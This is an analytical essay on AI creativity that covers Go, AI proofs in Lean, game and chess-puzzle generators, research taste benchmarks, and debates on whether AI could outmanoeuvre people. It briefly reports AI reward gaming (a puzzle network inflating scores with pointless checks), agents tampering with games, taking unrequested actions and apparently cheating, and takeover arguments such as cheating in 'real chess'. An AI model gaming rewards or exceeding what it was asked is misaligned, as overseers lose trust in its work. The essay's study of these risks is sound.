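Lean's rules are as strict as those of Go. They determine which steps are legal, and a proof succeeds if it ends at the theorem. Someone could in principle list every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check each one with Lean. If a theorem has a formal proof, this procedure will eventually find it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore existed before Claude found it, in the same sense that a winning plan for Go exists now. Anyone who dismisses move 37 as the result of searching a fixed space could dismiss these proofs for the same reason.

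One difference between Go and mathematics is that games of Go end, so a computer with unlimited time could work backwards from all the finished games to find who wins with perfect play. A search for a proof may never end, and failing to find one, however long the search, doesn't show that none exists. The logicians Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof from the usual axioms, and that no general procedure can sort the provable statements from the rest, so unlimited time would not be enough to solve mathematics.

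This matters less for invention than what a prover is allowed to do. Magnani calls Go players locked because they can't add stones of a new colour. In Lean, the prover can do something very similar, because it may define any new object it can describe in terms of existing ones and then prove things about it. The code in the Unique Games proof is such an object.

Choosing good definitions is a large part of what makes a hard proof possible. A defender of the game view can reply that definitions are only abbreviations and add no new theorems, since a proof stays valid when each one is replaced with what it stands for. But if a proof has 100 definitions, each of which uses the previous one twice, writing the last one out in full would take 2^99 copies of the first, or about 6 × 10^29. Nobody could find or store such a proof without the definitions.

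The freedom to choose intermediate goals is a weaker reason to distinguish mathematics from games. A prover can first prove another statement that will help later, but a Go player also builds influence for a later fight. Unlike the Go player's plan, which ends with the game, an intermediate theorem stays in the proof, and other people can use it for purposes its author never considered.

Evaluating proofs with Lean also requires human judgment. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to check that this is the statement they meant. Otherwise, a system could prove a badly worded version of a theorem instead of the intended one. Szeider checked the Lean statement for OpenAI's refutation and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

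Mathematicians also want more than correctness from a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, contrast formal proofs, which a machine can check without understanding them, with intelligible proofs, which convey ideas from one person to another. Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to focus less on solving a problem first and more on giving each result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether it is the right one in this sense.

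"Empty" is too harsh, since a proof would remove the condition from hundreds of existing theorems that begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". But De Toffoli and Duede are right that a proof can be judged both by whether the checker accepts it and by whether it gives mathematicians ideas they can use. By the first standard, proving a given statement is a one-player game with a very large number of legal moves. By the second, it is not a game, because no fixed rules determine whether an idea is useful.

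Go was so closed because it had a fixed evaluator and a complete list of possible actions. Mathematics, even by the checker's standard, has a fixed evaluator but no usable list of actions. A proof that depends on a newly defined object contains an invention outside the rules, in the sense that nobody had listed that action in advance, even though the proof answers someone else's question. People posed all the questions these systems worked on, and Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a colleague who refuses to call AI creative for that reason.

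### What the proofs add to move 37

The mathematical results are direct evidence that AI can invent things in mathematics, so we no longer need to infer this from how it plays Go.

Whether move 37 was an early sign of new ideas outside games depends on how much these systems have in common with AlphaGo.

| System | Where its knowledge came from | How it looks for answers |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Its own games and artificial puzzles | Tree search over a fixed list of moves |
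| AlphaEvolve | Human text and code, through its language model | Altering programs and keeping the better ones |
| AlphaProof | Human text, then its own successful proofs | Tree search over steps that a language model proposes |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 models | Human text, along with other training | Writing out long chains of reasoning, sometimes in teams |

AlphaTensor, the system most like AlphaGo, worked on the most game-like problem. The least game-like results came from the 2026 models, which resemble AlphaGo least. Their developers train such models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is close to how AlphaGo learned from winning. But the models also started with a vast amount of human mathematics, including the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Someone who believes that self-play and search work only within fixed rules can therefore accept all these proofs and credit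 them to what the models had read.

AlphaProof is the best link between games and other fields, because it applied AlphaZero's search to mathematical proofs, where the possible steps aren't listed in advance. It shows that a system can improve by learning from its successes in such a setting, but not how much that learning could achieve without human mathematics to start from.

AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had studied human games. A comparable test in mathematics would give a system only the axioms and a proof checker, and see whether it rediscovered prime numbers or calculus and then went further. This test would be much harder to set up. AlphaGo Zero could always play another game and learn who had won, but a system with only axioms can prove endless true statements of no interest, such as 1,847 + 2 = 1,849. It would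 need some way to decide which statements were worth proving.

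## Can an AI invent the game, and not only the move?

Deciding which statements are worth proving belongs to what Hassabis calls invention, the highest of his three levels of AI creativity. Budd and Scarfe trace the levels to a talk he gave on a panel at MIT in 2023. As Uzwyshyn describes them, a system interpolates when it stays within its existing data. It extrapolates when it goes beyond familiar patterns but follows the rules of its field, as AlphaGo did with move 37. It invents when it creates something entirely new.

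Hassabis's test for invention, which he restated in March 2026, is whether an AI could come up with a game as deep, elegant and "worthy of study" as Go. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says he would want to see several such inventions, which could include new physics or a conjecture that mathematicians agree is very meaningful. He thinks posing a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than solving a difficult problem.

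Hassabis's criteria for choosing AI problems suggest why current methods might not be able to invent a deep, elegant game. He looks for an enormous space of combinations, enough data or a simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to maximise. Possible rule sets for board games form an enormous space, and a computer can simulate any of them by playing, but nobody has a formula for depth or elegance that could serve as the objective.

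### Relativity from an old library

Hassabis also proposes training an AI only on material from 1910 or earlier and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His answer for now is "clearly no". Success would be easier to recognise than with a new game, because the graders already know the theory. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version, in which an AI has to rediscover a known breakthrough independently. People respond to its requests for experiments, but only for experiments that were possible at the time.

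The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried something similar on a small scale. He trained a model with 3.3 billion adjustable numbers on about 22 billion tokens (word fragments) of text from before 1900, and filtered out any mention of Einstein, relativity or quantum mechanics. He then gave it descriptions of experiments that had led physicists to those theories. One response included the conclusion that light must come in separate pieces, which is close to what Einstein proposed in 1905. The model's responses also explained particles by comparing them to steam engines and rivers.

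This result is weak evidence either way. The model was tiny by current standards, so we can't infer much from its failures about what a larger one could do. It is hard to credit the model with its successes because Hla chose which observations to show it, and in 1900 it was far from obvious which of the many puzzles in physics mattered. A reader who knows the right answer will also notice any sentence that resembles it, even among many strange ones.

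The cutoff date also matters, because a library that ends in 1910 includes special relativity and Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. An AI that derived general relativity from that library would have completed a theory that a person had begun, much as OpenAI's agents did with the Navier–Stokes equations, although the remaining step to general relativity was far larger.

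*Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge*, from the British research agency ARIA, describes a test that an AI can't pass by recalling physics it has learned. ARIA puts an AI called Albert into five virtual worlds whose scientific laws differ from Earth's, and Albert has to discover those laws by experiment. But people wrote the laws, so the test has the same limit as ARC-AGI-3.

### How Ludi bred Yavalath

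Programs were inventing board games years before anyone proposed these tests. Cameron Browne wrote one, Ludi, for the doctorate he completed at Queensland University of Technology in 2009. One of Ludi's games, Yavalath, went on sale. *GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) singles it out as a notable success in a field where success has been limited.

Ludi stored each game as a tree of rules, with branches for the board, the legal moves and the ways to win, so it could make new games by grafting a branch from one game onto another or changing a single part. It then played each new game against itself and measured how the play went. Some measures were objective, such as whether both sides had an equal chance of winning. Others estimated what players feel, such as excitement or unpredictability. Browne compared measures like these with people's rankings of existing games to find out which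 ones mattered.

In Yavalath, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons. A player wins by getting four in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. A player therefore has to get four without first getting three, for example by placing two pieces side by side, leaving a gap, placing a third piece beyond it in the same line, and then filling the gap.

The opponent has to block by filling the gap first. If the gap is also next to two of the opponent's own pieces in another line, the block makes three in a row and loses. So players can attack by forcing each other into bad squares, a kind of attack that an ordinary four-in-a-row game doesn't have.

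Line games are old, and so are games in which players must avoid making a pattern. Ludi combined the two in Yavalath, which Boden would call combinational creativity. The result is still a new set of rules, so it is a different kind of invention from move 37, which was played within the existing rules of Go. A publisher's interest suggests that people enjoy Yavalath, but we don't yet know whether it is deep, because people haven't studied it for centuries as they have Go.

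### A game inventor that would have rejected Go

Ludi's successor, Ludii, is a language that describes more than 1,000 board games as short programs, using terms such as "hop", "slide" and "board". Todd and colleagues used these programs to train a language model to suggest changes to games. They hid one bracketed piece of a program at a time and had the model fill it in, which gave them 49,968 training examples from 574 games.

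They then removed random parts of 14 games the model had not seen. It couldn't have memorised the missing parts, so it often wrote something plausible but different, which produced a new game.

The complete GAVEL system first discards games that a computer can't run or play. It then plays each remaining game 100 times with random moves and rejects it if one side wins far too often or players seldom have a choice. It plays each game that passes ten more times, using Monte Carlo tree search to choose moves for both sides, with a quarter of a second per move. GAVEL then scores these games from 0 to 1 on each of six measures.

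| Measure | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Balance | Both sides win about equally often |
| Decisiveness | Few games end in a draw |
| Completion | Games reach an end |
| Agency | Players usually have more than one legal move |
| Coverage | Pieces occupy much of the board at some point |
| Strategic depth | Tree search beats a player who moves at random |

The total is the harmonic mean, which is 6 divided by the sum of 1/m for each measure m. A single very low score therefore lowers the total sharply. A game with five perfect scores and one of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.85 but a harmonic mean of 0.4.

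Here, the search method that AlphaGo used to find good moves tests whole games, and it can detect an unfair one within minutes. But these measures are better at detecting bad games than at recognising good ones. Ten games are also too few to measure balance precisely, since luck alone would reduce the balance score of a perfectly fair game without draws to about 0.75 on average.

GAVEL also stops any game that reaches 50 moves per player and counts it as a draw. Todd and colleagues accept that this excludes many potentially interesting games, because longer ones would take too much computing. Go is one example, since a typical game lasts about 150 moves, or 75 per player, and most would not finish. With the minimum score of 0.01 for both decisiveness and completion, and perfect scores for everything else, Go's total would be about 0.03, so GAVEL would probably have discarded Go if it had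 invented it.

To keep its games varied, GAVEL sorts them by type into an archive of 1,600 slots, and each new game competes only with the one in its own slot. One run of 500 rounds produced 185 new games, 130 of which passed the basic checks. Of those, 29 were in slots that no game in the Ludii collection occupied.

People familiar with the collection then tried the promising ones. They particularly liked a descendant of Yavalath called YavaGo, in which five in a row wins and four in a row loses. YavaGo also uses Go's rule that surrounding enemy pieces removes them. A player can capture the piece that was blocking a line, reviving an old threat and creating a new one with a single move.

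GAVEL sometimes added things that did nothing, such as dice that no rule mentioned. Todd and colleagues say that good scores are far from sufficient evidence that a game is interesting, and their trials with people were only preliminary. Still, GAVEL did more than AlphaZero did in the chess-variant study, where people chose the rules and AlphaZero only tested them. GAVEL searched over sets of rules, as Wiggins thought a creative system could, but only those that Ludii can express.

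### Chess puzzles and the people who pick them

A chess puzzle is much smaller than a game, but its composer, like a game's inventor, has to please people, usually with a position in which only one surprising move wins. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a network on puzzles that the chess site Lichess had found in real games, then rewarded it for making better ones. An illegal position scored −2, a legal one 0, and a good puzzle 1.

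A good puzzle had to have a single solution, meaning that the best move's winning chances were at least 50 percentage points higher than the next best move's. It also had to be counter-intuitive. The researchers measured this mainly by how deeply Stockfish had to search before it found the solution, and they gave solutions that captured pieces a slightly lower score. They chose the weights for this measure by testing it on 39 positions that people would find counter-intuitive and 45 that they would not, so the evaluator was partly based on examples of human taste.

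The share of positions that met both conditions rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in Lichess's own collection. But the network also found ways to earn rewards without composing better puzzles. It repeatedly produced the same puzzle and filled the board with extra queens and knights. It also produced positions where the defender could give pointless checks, which made Stockfish search longer. The researchers had to add rules about variety and the number of pieces.

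Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Source | Creativity | Fun |
|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 |
| AI, selected automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 |
| AI, selected with human help | 2.48 | 2.56 |

The AI's best puzzles and those from books are about equal in creativity, given how few puzzles were compared. The gap between the two AI rows is larger. Some of it may be due to the generators, since the researchers drew the hand-picked puzzles from several methods, but human selection probably explains a good deal of it. In one puzzle from the hand-picked booklet, White gives up both rooks, the second with a quiet queen move into the corner, and the queen and bishop win on their own.

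Three well-known experts, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, praised the booklet as creative. Feng and colleagues had drawn their definition of creativity partly from books by Avni and Levitt, so those two were well placed to judge whether the puzzles met the definition, but they could not assess the definition independently. The researchers conclude that human experts must still be the final judges of creativity.

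A follow-up, *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026), lets the user specify the winning move in advance, and the generator builds a position around it. This also made the generator less likely to repeat itself, because different winning moves require different positions.

### Questions that experts took up

Mathematicians have been working on conjectures generated by computer since the 1980s. Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti searched for inequalities that held in all its example graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points in which no two are directly joined. For four points in a row, the average distance is about 1.67 and the largest such set has two points. Fan Chung published a proof in 1988.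 Experts did take up this conjecture, though it is much less important than the Riemann hypothesis.

Hassabis gives a recent example from biology. An AI co-scientist, in which several agents debate ideas, arrived at the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. This is evidence that an AI can propose a hypothesis that experts consider worth years of work, but it doesn't show that an AI has led experts to a new idea, because the researchers already had this one.

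A much larger test had a less encouraging result. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared them with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The agents largely matched the broad directions but fell far behind in the concrete approaches.

Agreement with experts is a doubtful measure of inventiveness, since by that measure move 37 would have been a mistake. But Zhong and colleagues also had experts review AI proposals and human papers without telling them which were which. The AI proposals fell furthest behind on expected chance of success, and those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. Most of the unusual ideas were apparently bad rather than opportunities that people had missed.

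Most unusual research ideas are bad, as are most unusual moves in Go. But AlphaGo could examine thousands of continuations in seconds, and researchers have no comparable way to test an unusual idea.

### TASTE

Someone without a quick test has to rely on judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals in each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

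Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time about which of two proposals was better. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements they made after discussion and with strong confidence, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. The final test consists of 92 such pairs, so it leaves out most of the close decisions.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even this result is barely better than guessing. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same prompt, models give too much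 weight to how well each one answers it.

Almost all the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so their skill at carrying out tasks did not make them good at judging proposals.

The test has weaknesses. A reader of *TASTE* calculated on the forum LessWrong that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote out very little reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. The labels also record which proposals the researchers preferred rather than which would have worked. A model that disagreed with them could be right, as AlphaGo was about the fifth line, but scores near chance give no reason to think so.

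Some research depends less on this kind of judgement. Anthropic built automated researchers that each try to correct one kind of unwanted behaviour in another model. They search the literature, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes and repeat this many times to raise its scores on safety benchmarks. Benchmark scores show whether a fix works, so no person has to judge it. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving in such tasks, and why.

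### Missing evaluator or moving standard?

One explanation for these results is that inventing games and questions requires an evaluator that nobody can write down. Go would have failed GAVEL's measures, the puzzle generator earned rewards for pointless checks, and even experienced researchers often disagreed about proposals. In each case, the criteria that someone could write as a formula left out much of what people cared about.

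A machine might still learn the rest. Nobody could write down how to judge a Go position either, but AlphaGo's value network learned to do it from 30 million positions. The rules of Go determined who won each of those games, whereas Feng and colleagues had 84 examples of what people find counter-intuitive. The difficulty may be a shortage of reliable judgements rather than a limit on what machines can learn in principle. Human game designers have no formula for depth, so they watch people play and change whatever bores the players. A program could learn from players too, though far more slowly than from self-play.

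Häggström instead argues that critics are moving the goalposts more frantically than ever. Less than a week after the news of the Riemann hypothesis proof, a fellow researcher told him that AI lacks genuine creativity because it has never posed a question as prestigious as that one. Häggström replies that AI can't meet this standard "almost by definition", because a problem takes years to acquire such prestige and the best models have been doing independent research-level mathematics for less than a year.

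The history of the Riemann hypothesis supports his point about prestige. Riemann mentioned it in passing in 1859 and set aside the search for a proof because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose. David Hilbert put it on his famous list of problems in 1900. If an AI had posed an equally good question this autumn, mathematicians would probably not know yet how good it was.

His charge of moving the goalposts doesn't apply to everyone. Hassabis had ranked invention above extrapolation by 2023. Months before an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, he named it as the kind of question an AI should be able to pose, so he can't have raised the standard in response to the proof. But in the Hassabis and Manyika interview he also listed learning a new game among the things language models couldn't do. By September GPT-6 Astra had mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so that example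 no longer holds.

Expecting an AI to invent a game as good as Go is also asking far more than we ask of people. Nobody knows who invented Go, or whether any one person did, and players have changed its board and rules over the centuries. We would call someone inventive for designing a board game that a publisher accepted or composing a puzzle that grandmasters admired. Programs have done both, with people choosing the best results.

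A fairer test would set a standard that a good human designer could meet, and set it before the AI tries. A publisher could release games by people and by programs without naming the designers, and count how many players each game still has after a year. The players would judge the games, so nobody would need to write down what makes a game deep. The program would have to choose its own entries, because human selection played a large part in the success of the chess booklet and YavaGo.

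## Do surprising game moves foreshadow surprising strategies against people?

In the debate over AI risk, people use the game results to predict what a very capable AI would do if it worked against us. They argue that AlphaGo surprised Lee Sedol on a board where every legal move was visible, so a stronger system might surprise companies or governments with plans they had not thought to guard against. Sceptics reply that board games are unusually favourable to machines.

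### Hard to predict the moves, easy to predict the winner

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that people would lose a conflict with an AI much smarter than they are. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they give the example of the chess engine Stockfish 17. They couldn't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play at least as well as it does, but "it's easy to predict that it will win". They expect the same of an AI that steers events in the real world, with its steps becoming harder to predict and its success easier to predict as it gets smarter.

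The claim about moves is almost true by definition. The claim about the winner depends on already knowing who is stronger. In chess we know this from an enormous number of games, but we have no comparable record of conflicts between AI and people. Chess therefore shows what it would be like to face a much stronger opponent, but it doesn't show that an AI would be much stronger than people outside chess.

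Yudkowsky had described the underlying idea ten years earlier in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), on the online encyclopedia Arbital. He called an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when "we can't hold all of an agent's possibilities inside our own minds". Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

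Yudkowsky also points out that an AI can be unpredictable even if it is less competent than a person, when it searches among possibilities that people handle badly. He thinks most stories about surprising algorithms can be read this way. A surprising move in Go is not, by itself, evidence of superior ability either. AlphaGo's strange move early in game five was probably a mistake, and the program that beats KataGo with rings loses to amateurs.

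He reserves the term "strong" uncontainability for an agent that wins by using facts we don't know. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand the idea of running river water over its surfaces. But they couldn't tell from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would work, because the physics behind it was undiscovered. Move 37 doesn't fit this definition, because professionals already knew all the rules of Go, though players may miss some of the consequences of those rules.

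Two other Arbital pages argue that the world outside games leaves more room for surprises. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to us, if we can't search it for all the best strategies and can't easily prove that some outcome is out of reach. Its spectrum of domains starts with noughts and crosses, chess and Go as purely logical games, then moves to noughts and crosses played in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole.

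*Real is rich* explains why a physical game has so many more possibilities. A player in a real chess match could annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, switch pieces while they look away, or sabotage the cameras to make them look like a cheat. The page proposes that we assume almost any superintelligence has at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable. The only exceptions are systems whose options are no more complicated than reporting what follows from the standard axioms of set theory. The one-third figure is meant to make a vague claim more precise, and is not derived from anything.

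An AI has to find a strategy before it can surprise anyone with it, and searching is harder in a richer domain, even though the list of ways to cheat at chess is convincing evidence of what is possible. AlphaGo needed its networks because it couldn't exhaustively search even ten moves ahead, and including every action in the physical world would make the search far harder. AI agents have already tampered with games and taken unrequested actions on real websites, so they can consider actions other than legal game moves, but the tricks they used were already known.

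*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that chess programs beat people by applying familiar principles more consistently, not by finding secret shortcuts. Like people, they control the centre, protect the king and attack weaknesses. This fits AlphaZero's largely familiar chess concepts, but it understates how far programs overturned standard openings in Go and backgammon. It also makes the risk argument less dependent on creativity, since an AI could win without surprising anyone if it made slightly better ordinary decisions every time.

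### How much room is there above human skill?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that many real tasks leave as much room for improvement as chess did, and they predict that AI will "blow past human performance" in only a small number of them. They attribute the machines' advantage in chess mainly to speed, which matters little in most other work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people stay in charge of the whole system.

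Kapoor and Narayanan argue that in many other areas, chance sets a limit that people have nearly reached. They call what remains "irreducible error". Nobody can call fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time, for example. Kapoor and Narayanan think predicting elections is closer to this than to chess. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

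In *AI Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same argument, Narayanan adds that AI is also limited by missing knowledge. In medical research, for example, an AI can't work out by thought alone what a new drug does in the body if the relevant facts are unknown. Someone has to run a trial, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect societies to restrict how fast AI developers can experiment on people.

Speed is not a complete explanation even for games. Stockfish 8 examined almost 900 times as many positions per second as AlphaZero and still lost their match. Backgammon experts had 30 years to reconsider slotting, but they probably lacked reliable evidence more than time to think, because the dice can hide a small difference between two plays for thousands of games. TD-Gammon's rollouts supplied those games. Backgammon also shows that experts' habits can be wrong even in a domain with a lot of luck.

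*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is a parable about believing that skill stops at one's own level. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. A sceptical neighbour points out that Humman would need a rating of about 2,330 to have those odds against a player rated 2,400. Humman loses, blames luck, and proposes that he and the master play as a team, arguing that each must have strengths the other lacks. The master declines, saying that team chess is a very small niche and that Humman is unlikely to have any useful advice for him. The neighbour later adds that the master would take longer to explain a position to Humman than to solve it alone.

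The parable is a good answer to anyone who says intelligence can't exceed the human level. It is less effective against Kapoor and Narayanan, who accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing and that a person can add hardly anything to a chess engine. Their claim is about how many tasks are like chess in this respect. The master in the parable even says that the possibilities of chess are "not as wide as the Earth", and that one player can simply be better than another in this smaller universe.

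The number of such tasks is growing. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* argues that more problems are becoming like chess. When it appeared, the best models could solve about a quarter of the problems in two tests designed to be extremely hard for human experts. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures, which shows that performance in advanced mathematics can go far beyond human skill. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, compares their position to past views of computer chess and argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be.

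Mathematics is a poor guide to elections, though, because proofs contain no irreducible error. The two essays agree more than they seem to if machines can check the answers to most of the tasks that have come to resemble chess.

### Do long plans beat people?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that superior intelligence brings "diminishing returns" in long-range strategy. They distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategies whose value takes years to show. They expect AI to be much better at the first kind, and write that "an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI CEO".

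Barak and Edelman reason that complicated systems become unpredictable. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple one, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until both do about as well as the seasonal average. Plans that depend on many people reacting in particular ways should fail for the same reason. In chess, an engine may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every reply, and the only explanation may be a huge tree of variations. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that a company could benefit from a plan like that, and doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly.

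They support this with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. The chief executives of large companies averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, members of parliament about 0.7 and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

Barak and Edelman also posted their essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* on the forum LessWrong, where many of the replies are good. One commenter pointed out that if leaders also need luck or charisma, selecting for those traits lowers leaders' average test score even if intelligence helps at every level. The data also cover only the human range, so we can't learn from them about a system as far above doctors as AlphaZero is above grandmasters.

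Vanessa Kosoy objected to the use of chaos theory. She argued that chaos erases the influence of a system's starting point if the system stays within bounds, but an agent can keep accumulating money and technology for a long time. Barak replied that long-run outcomes have a predictable part as well as a chaotic one, and that simple rules capture the predictable part about as well as anything can.

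Neither side said much about how a chess player wins. Stockfish does not need to foresee the whole game, because it chooses again after every reply. This can matter a lot. In a hypothetical long contest, the more skilled player might gain an average of 0.1 points per decision, while luck typically adds or takes away 1 point.

| Decisions | Chance that the more skilled side is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
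| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

Even when luck dominates each decision and there is no long plan, the more skilled side almost always wins in the end, but only if the luck at each step is independent and no single event decides everything. A business that makes thousands of similar loans comes close to meeting these conditions, while a government that goes to war once does not. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore works much better against elaborate plans than against an AI that keeps making slightly better short-term choices.

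They also reply that the AI's opponents would be people with AI tools of their own. Chess supports this reply, since a beginner who copies an engine's moves plays exactly as well as the engine. But people's ability to compete with the AI would depend heavily on whether they could trust their tools to do what they wanted. Chess engines are a misleading example because they reliably do this, whereas one commenter noted that ChatGPT often didn't, which made it less useful.

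Some positions are lost regardless of skill. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* imagines a superintelligence that starts a chess game with only its king and pawns, and loses to a mediocre player with a full set. The example shows that resources matter as well as intelligence, but it is weak evidence about which side would have them, since an AI that businesses and governments use every day would not start at such a disadvantage.

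Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, had achieved very little outside games. That claim is out of date, because developers now use it to train models that solve research problems in mathematics. But those successes fit their main prediction well, because a proof can be judged on its own merits.

### What AlphaZero had that most strategists lack

AlphaZero became superhuman under four favourable conditions. The rules gave it an exact simulator, so a practice game was the same as a real one. It could play millions of games, and losing them used up only computing time. Each game ended quickly with an unambiguous result. And its opponent was limited to the same kinds of moves.

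Progress is much slower without the first two. *Lab vs. Life* says that AlphaZero needed about three hours of training to play chess better than any person in history. Developers of driverless cars also repeatedly tried, collected data and improved, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this took them over two decades. A crash in traffic can hurt people, so the developers couldn't add trials as freely as DeepMind could add games.

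The certainty of a game's result matters just as much. *Inference Scaling fLaws*, an earlier study by Kapoor and Narayanan, examined systems that keep generating code until a test accepts it. If the test was even slightly imperfect, performance in many realistic settings peaked and then fell after about ten attempts.

Suppose that one proposal in 100 is right, and that a test passes every right proposal and 5% of the wrong ones. Among 10,000 proposals, the test passes 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17% of those that pass are right. Testing more proposals doesn't raise that percentage. With a perfect test it would be 100%, and a system could keep trying until something passed. This is why search could find a shoulder hit on the fifth line that people had thought was bad, and why the same approach would mostly produce false discoveries in a field with unreliable tests.

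The table applies the four conditions to three kinds of contest that come up in arguments about AI risk.

| Condition | Finding software flaws | Running a business | Winning a political dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator | Often, with a copy of the software | No | No |
| Cheap, repeatable trials | Yes on a copy, fewer on a live system | Only for some decisions | Very few |
| Quick and certain result | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |
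| Opponent limited to the same moves | No | No | No |

**Software flaws.** A program is a set of exact rules, and anyone with a copy can run it as often as they like. It is usually clear whether an attempt to make it do something forbidden has worked. In his reply to Kosoy, Barak called hacking "a fairly well-specified endeavor" because people catalogue flaws and can verify that an attack works. He used this to argue that an AI wouldn't need long-term goals to hack, but it is also a reason to expect superhuman skill at hacking.

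AI systems already find previously unknown flaws. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agree that AI misuse is a real risk. They also accept that their usual reason for expecting slow change doesn't apply to attackers, who don't have to wait for large organisations to change how they work.

Carrying out a real attack is less like playing a game than finding a flaw is. The target may run a different version of the software, and a failed attempt may alert its owners. Defenders can also repair the flaw or disconnect a machine, which has no equivalent in Go. They can run the same search on their own software first, and Kapoor and Narayanan think testing models before release could give them time for this. A surprising method of attack may therefore work only once, whereas the early 3-3 invasion remained a good move after everyone had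 learned it.

**Running a business.** Only some of this work meets the conditions. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, and that Google hadn't reported whether they copied existing code. Small operating systems are a common student project, so the result is weak evidence of novelty, but it adds to the evidence that agents can work on a long, checkable task with little or no help.

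A choice of which product to build is much harder to check. A company sees what happened after its decision but not what would have happened after the alternative, and by the time the result is clear, the market has changed. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning largely overlooks this kind of problem, which economists call Knightian uncertainty when nobody can put a number on it. They say that systems trained by reward often fail in unforeseen situations. KataGo failed against an unfamiliar shape even though the rules had not changed, and a new law or a competitor's invention is a much larger surprise.

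Many of the obstacles also lie outside the AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that an AI can't remove such limits by improving its own design. A company still needs customers, permits and lenders, however good its strategy is. The Google project provides evidence about Barak and Edelman's AI engineer but almost none about the AI CEO.

Political strategies are harder to test than moves in Go. An election gives a clear result, but only every few years, and it doesn't show which speech or promise won it. A party also can't replay the same campaign with a different slogan, because the people involved remember earlier attempts. Those people can also change the contest itself by forming a coalition, going to court or refusing to negotiate, whereas Go players can't add another player during a game.

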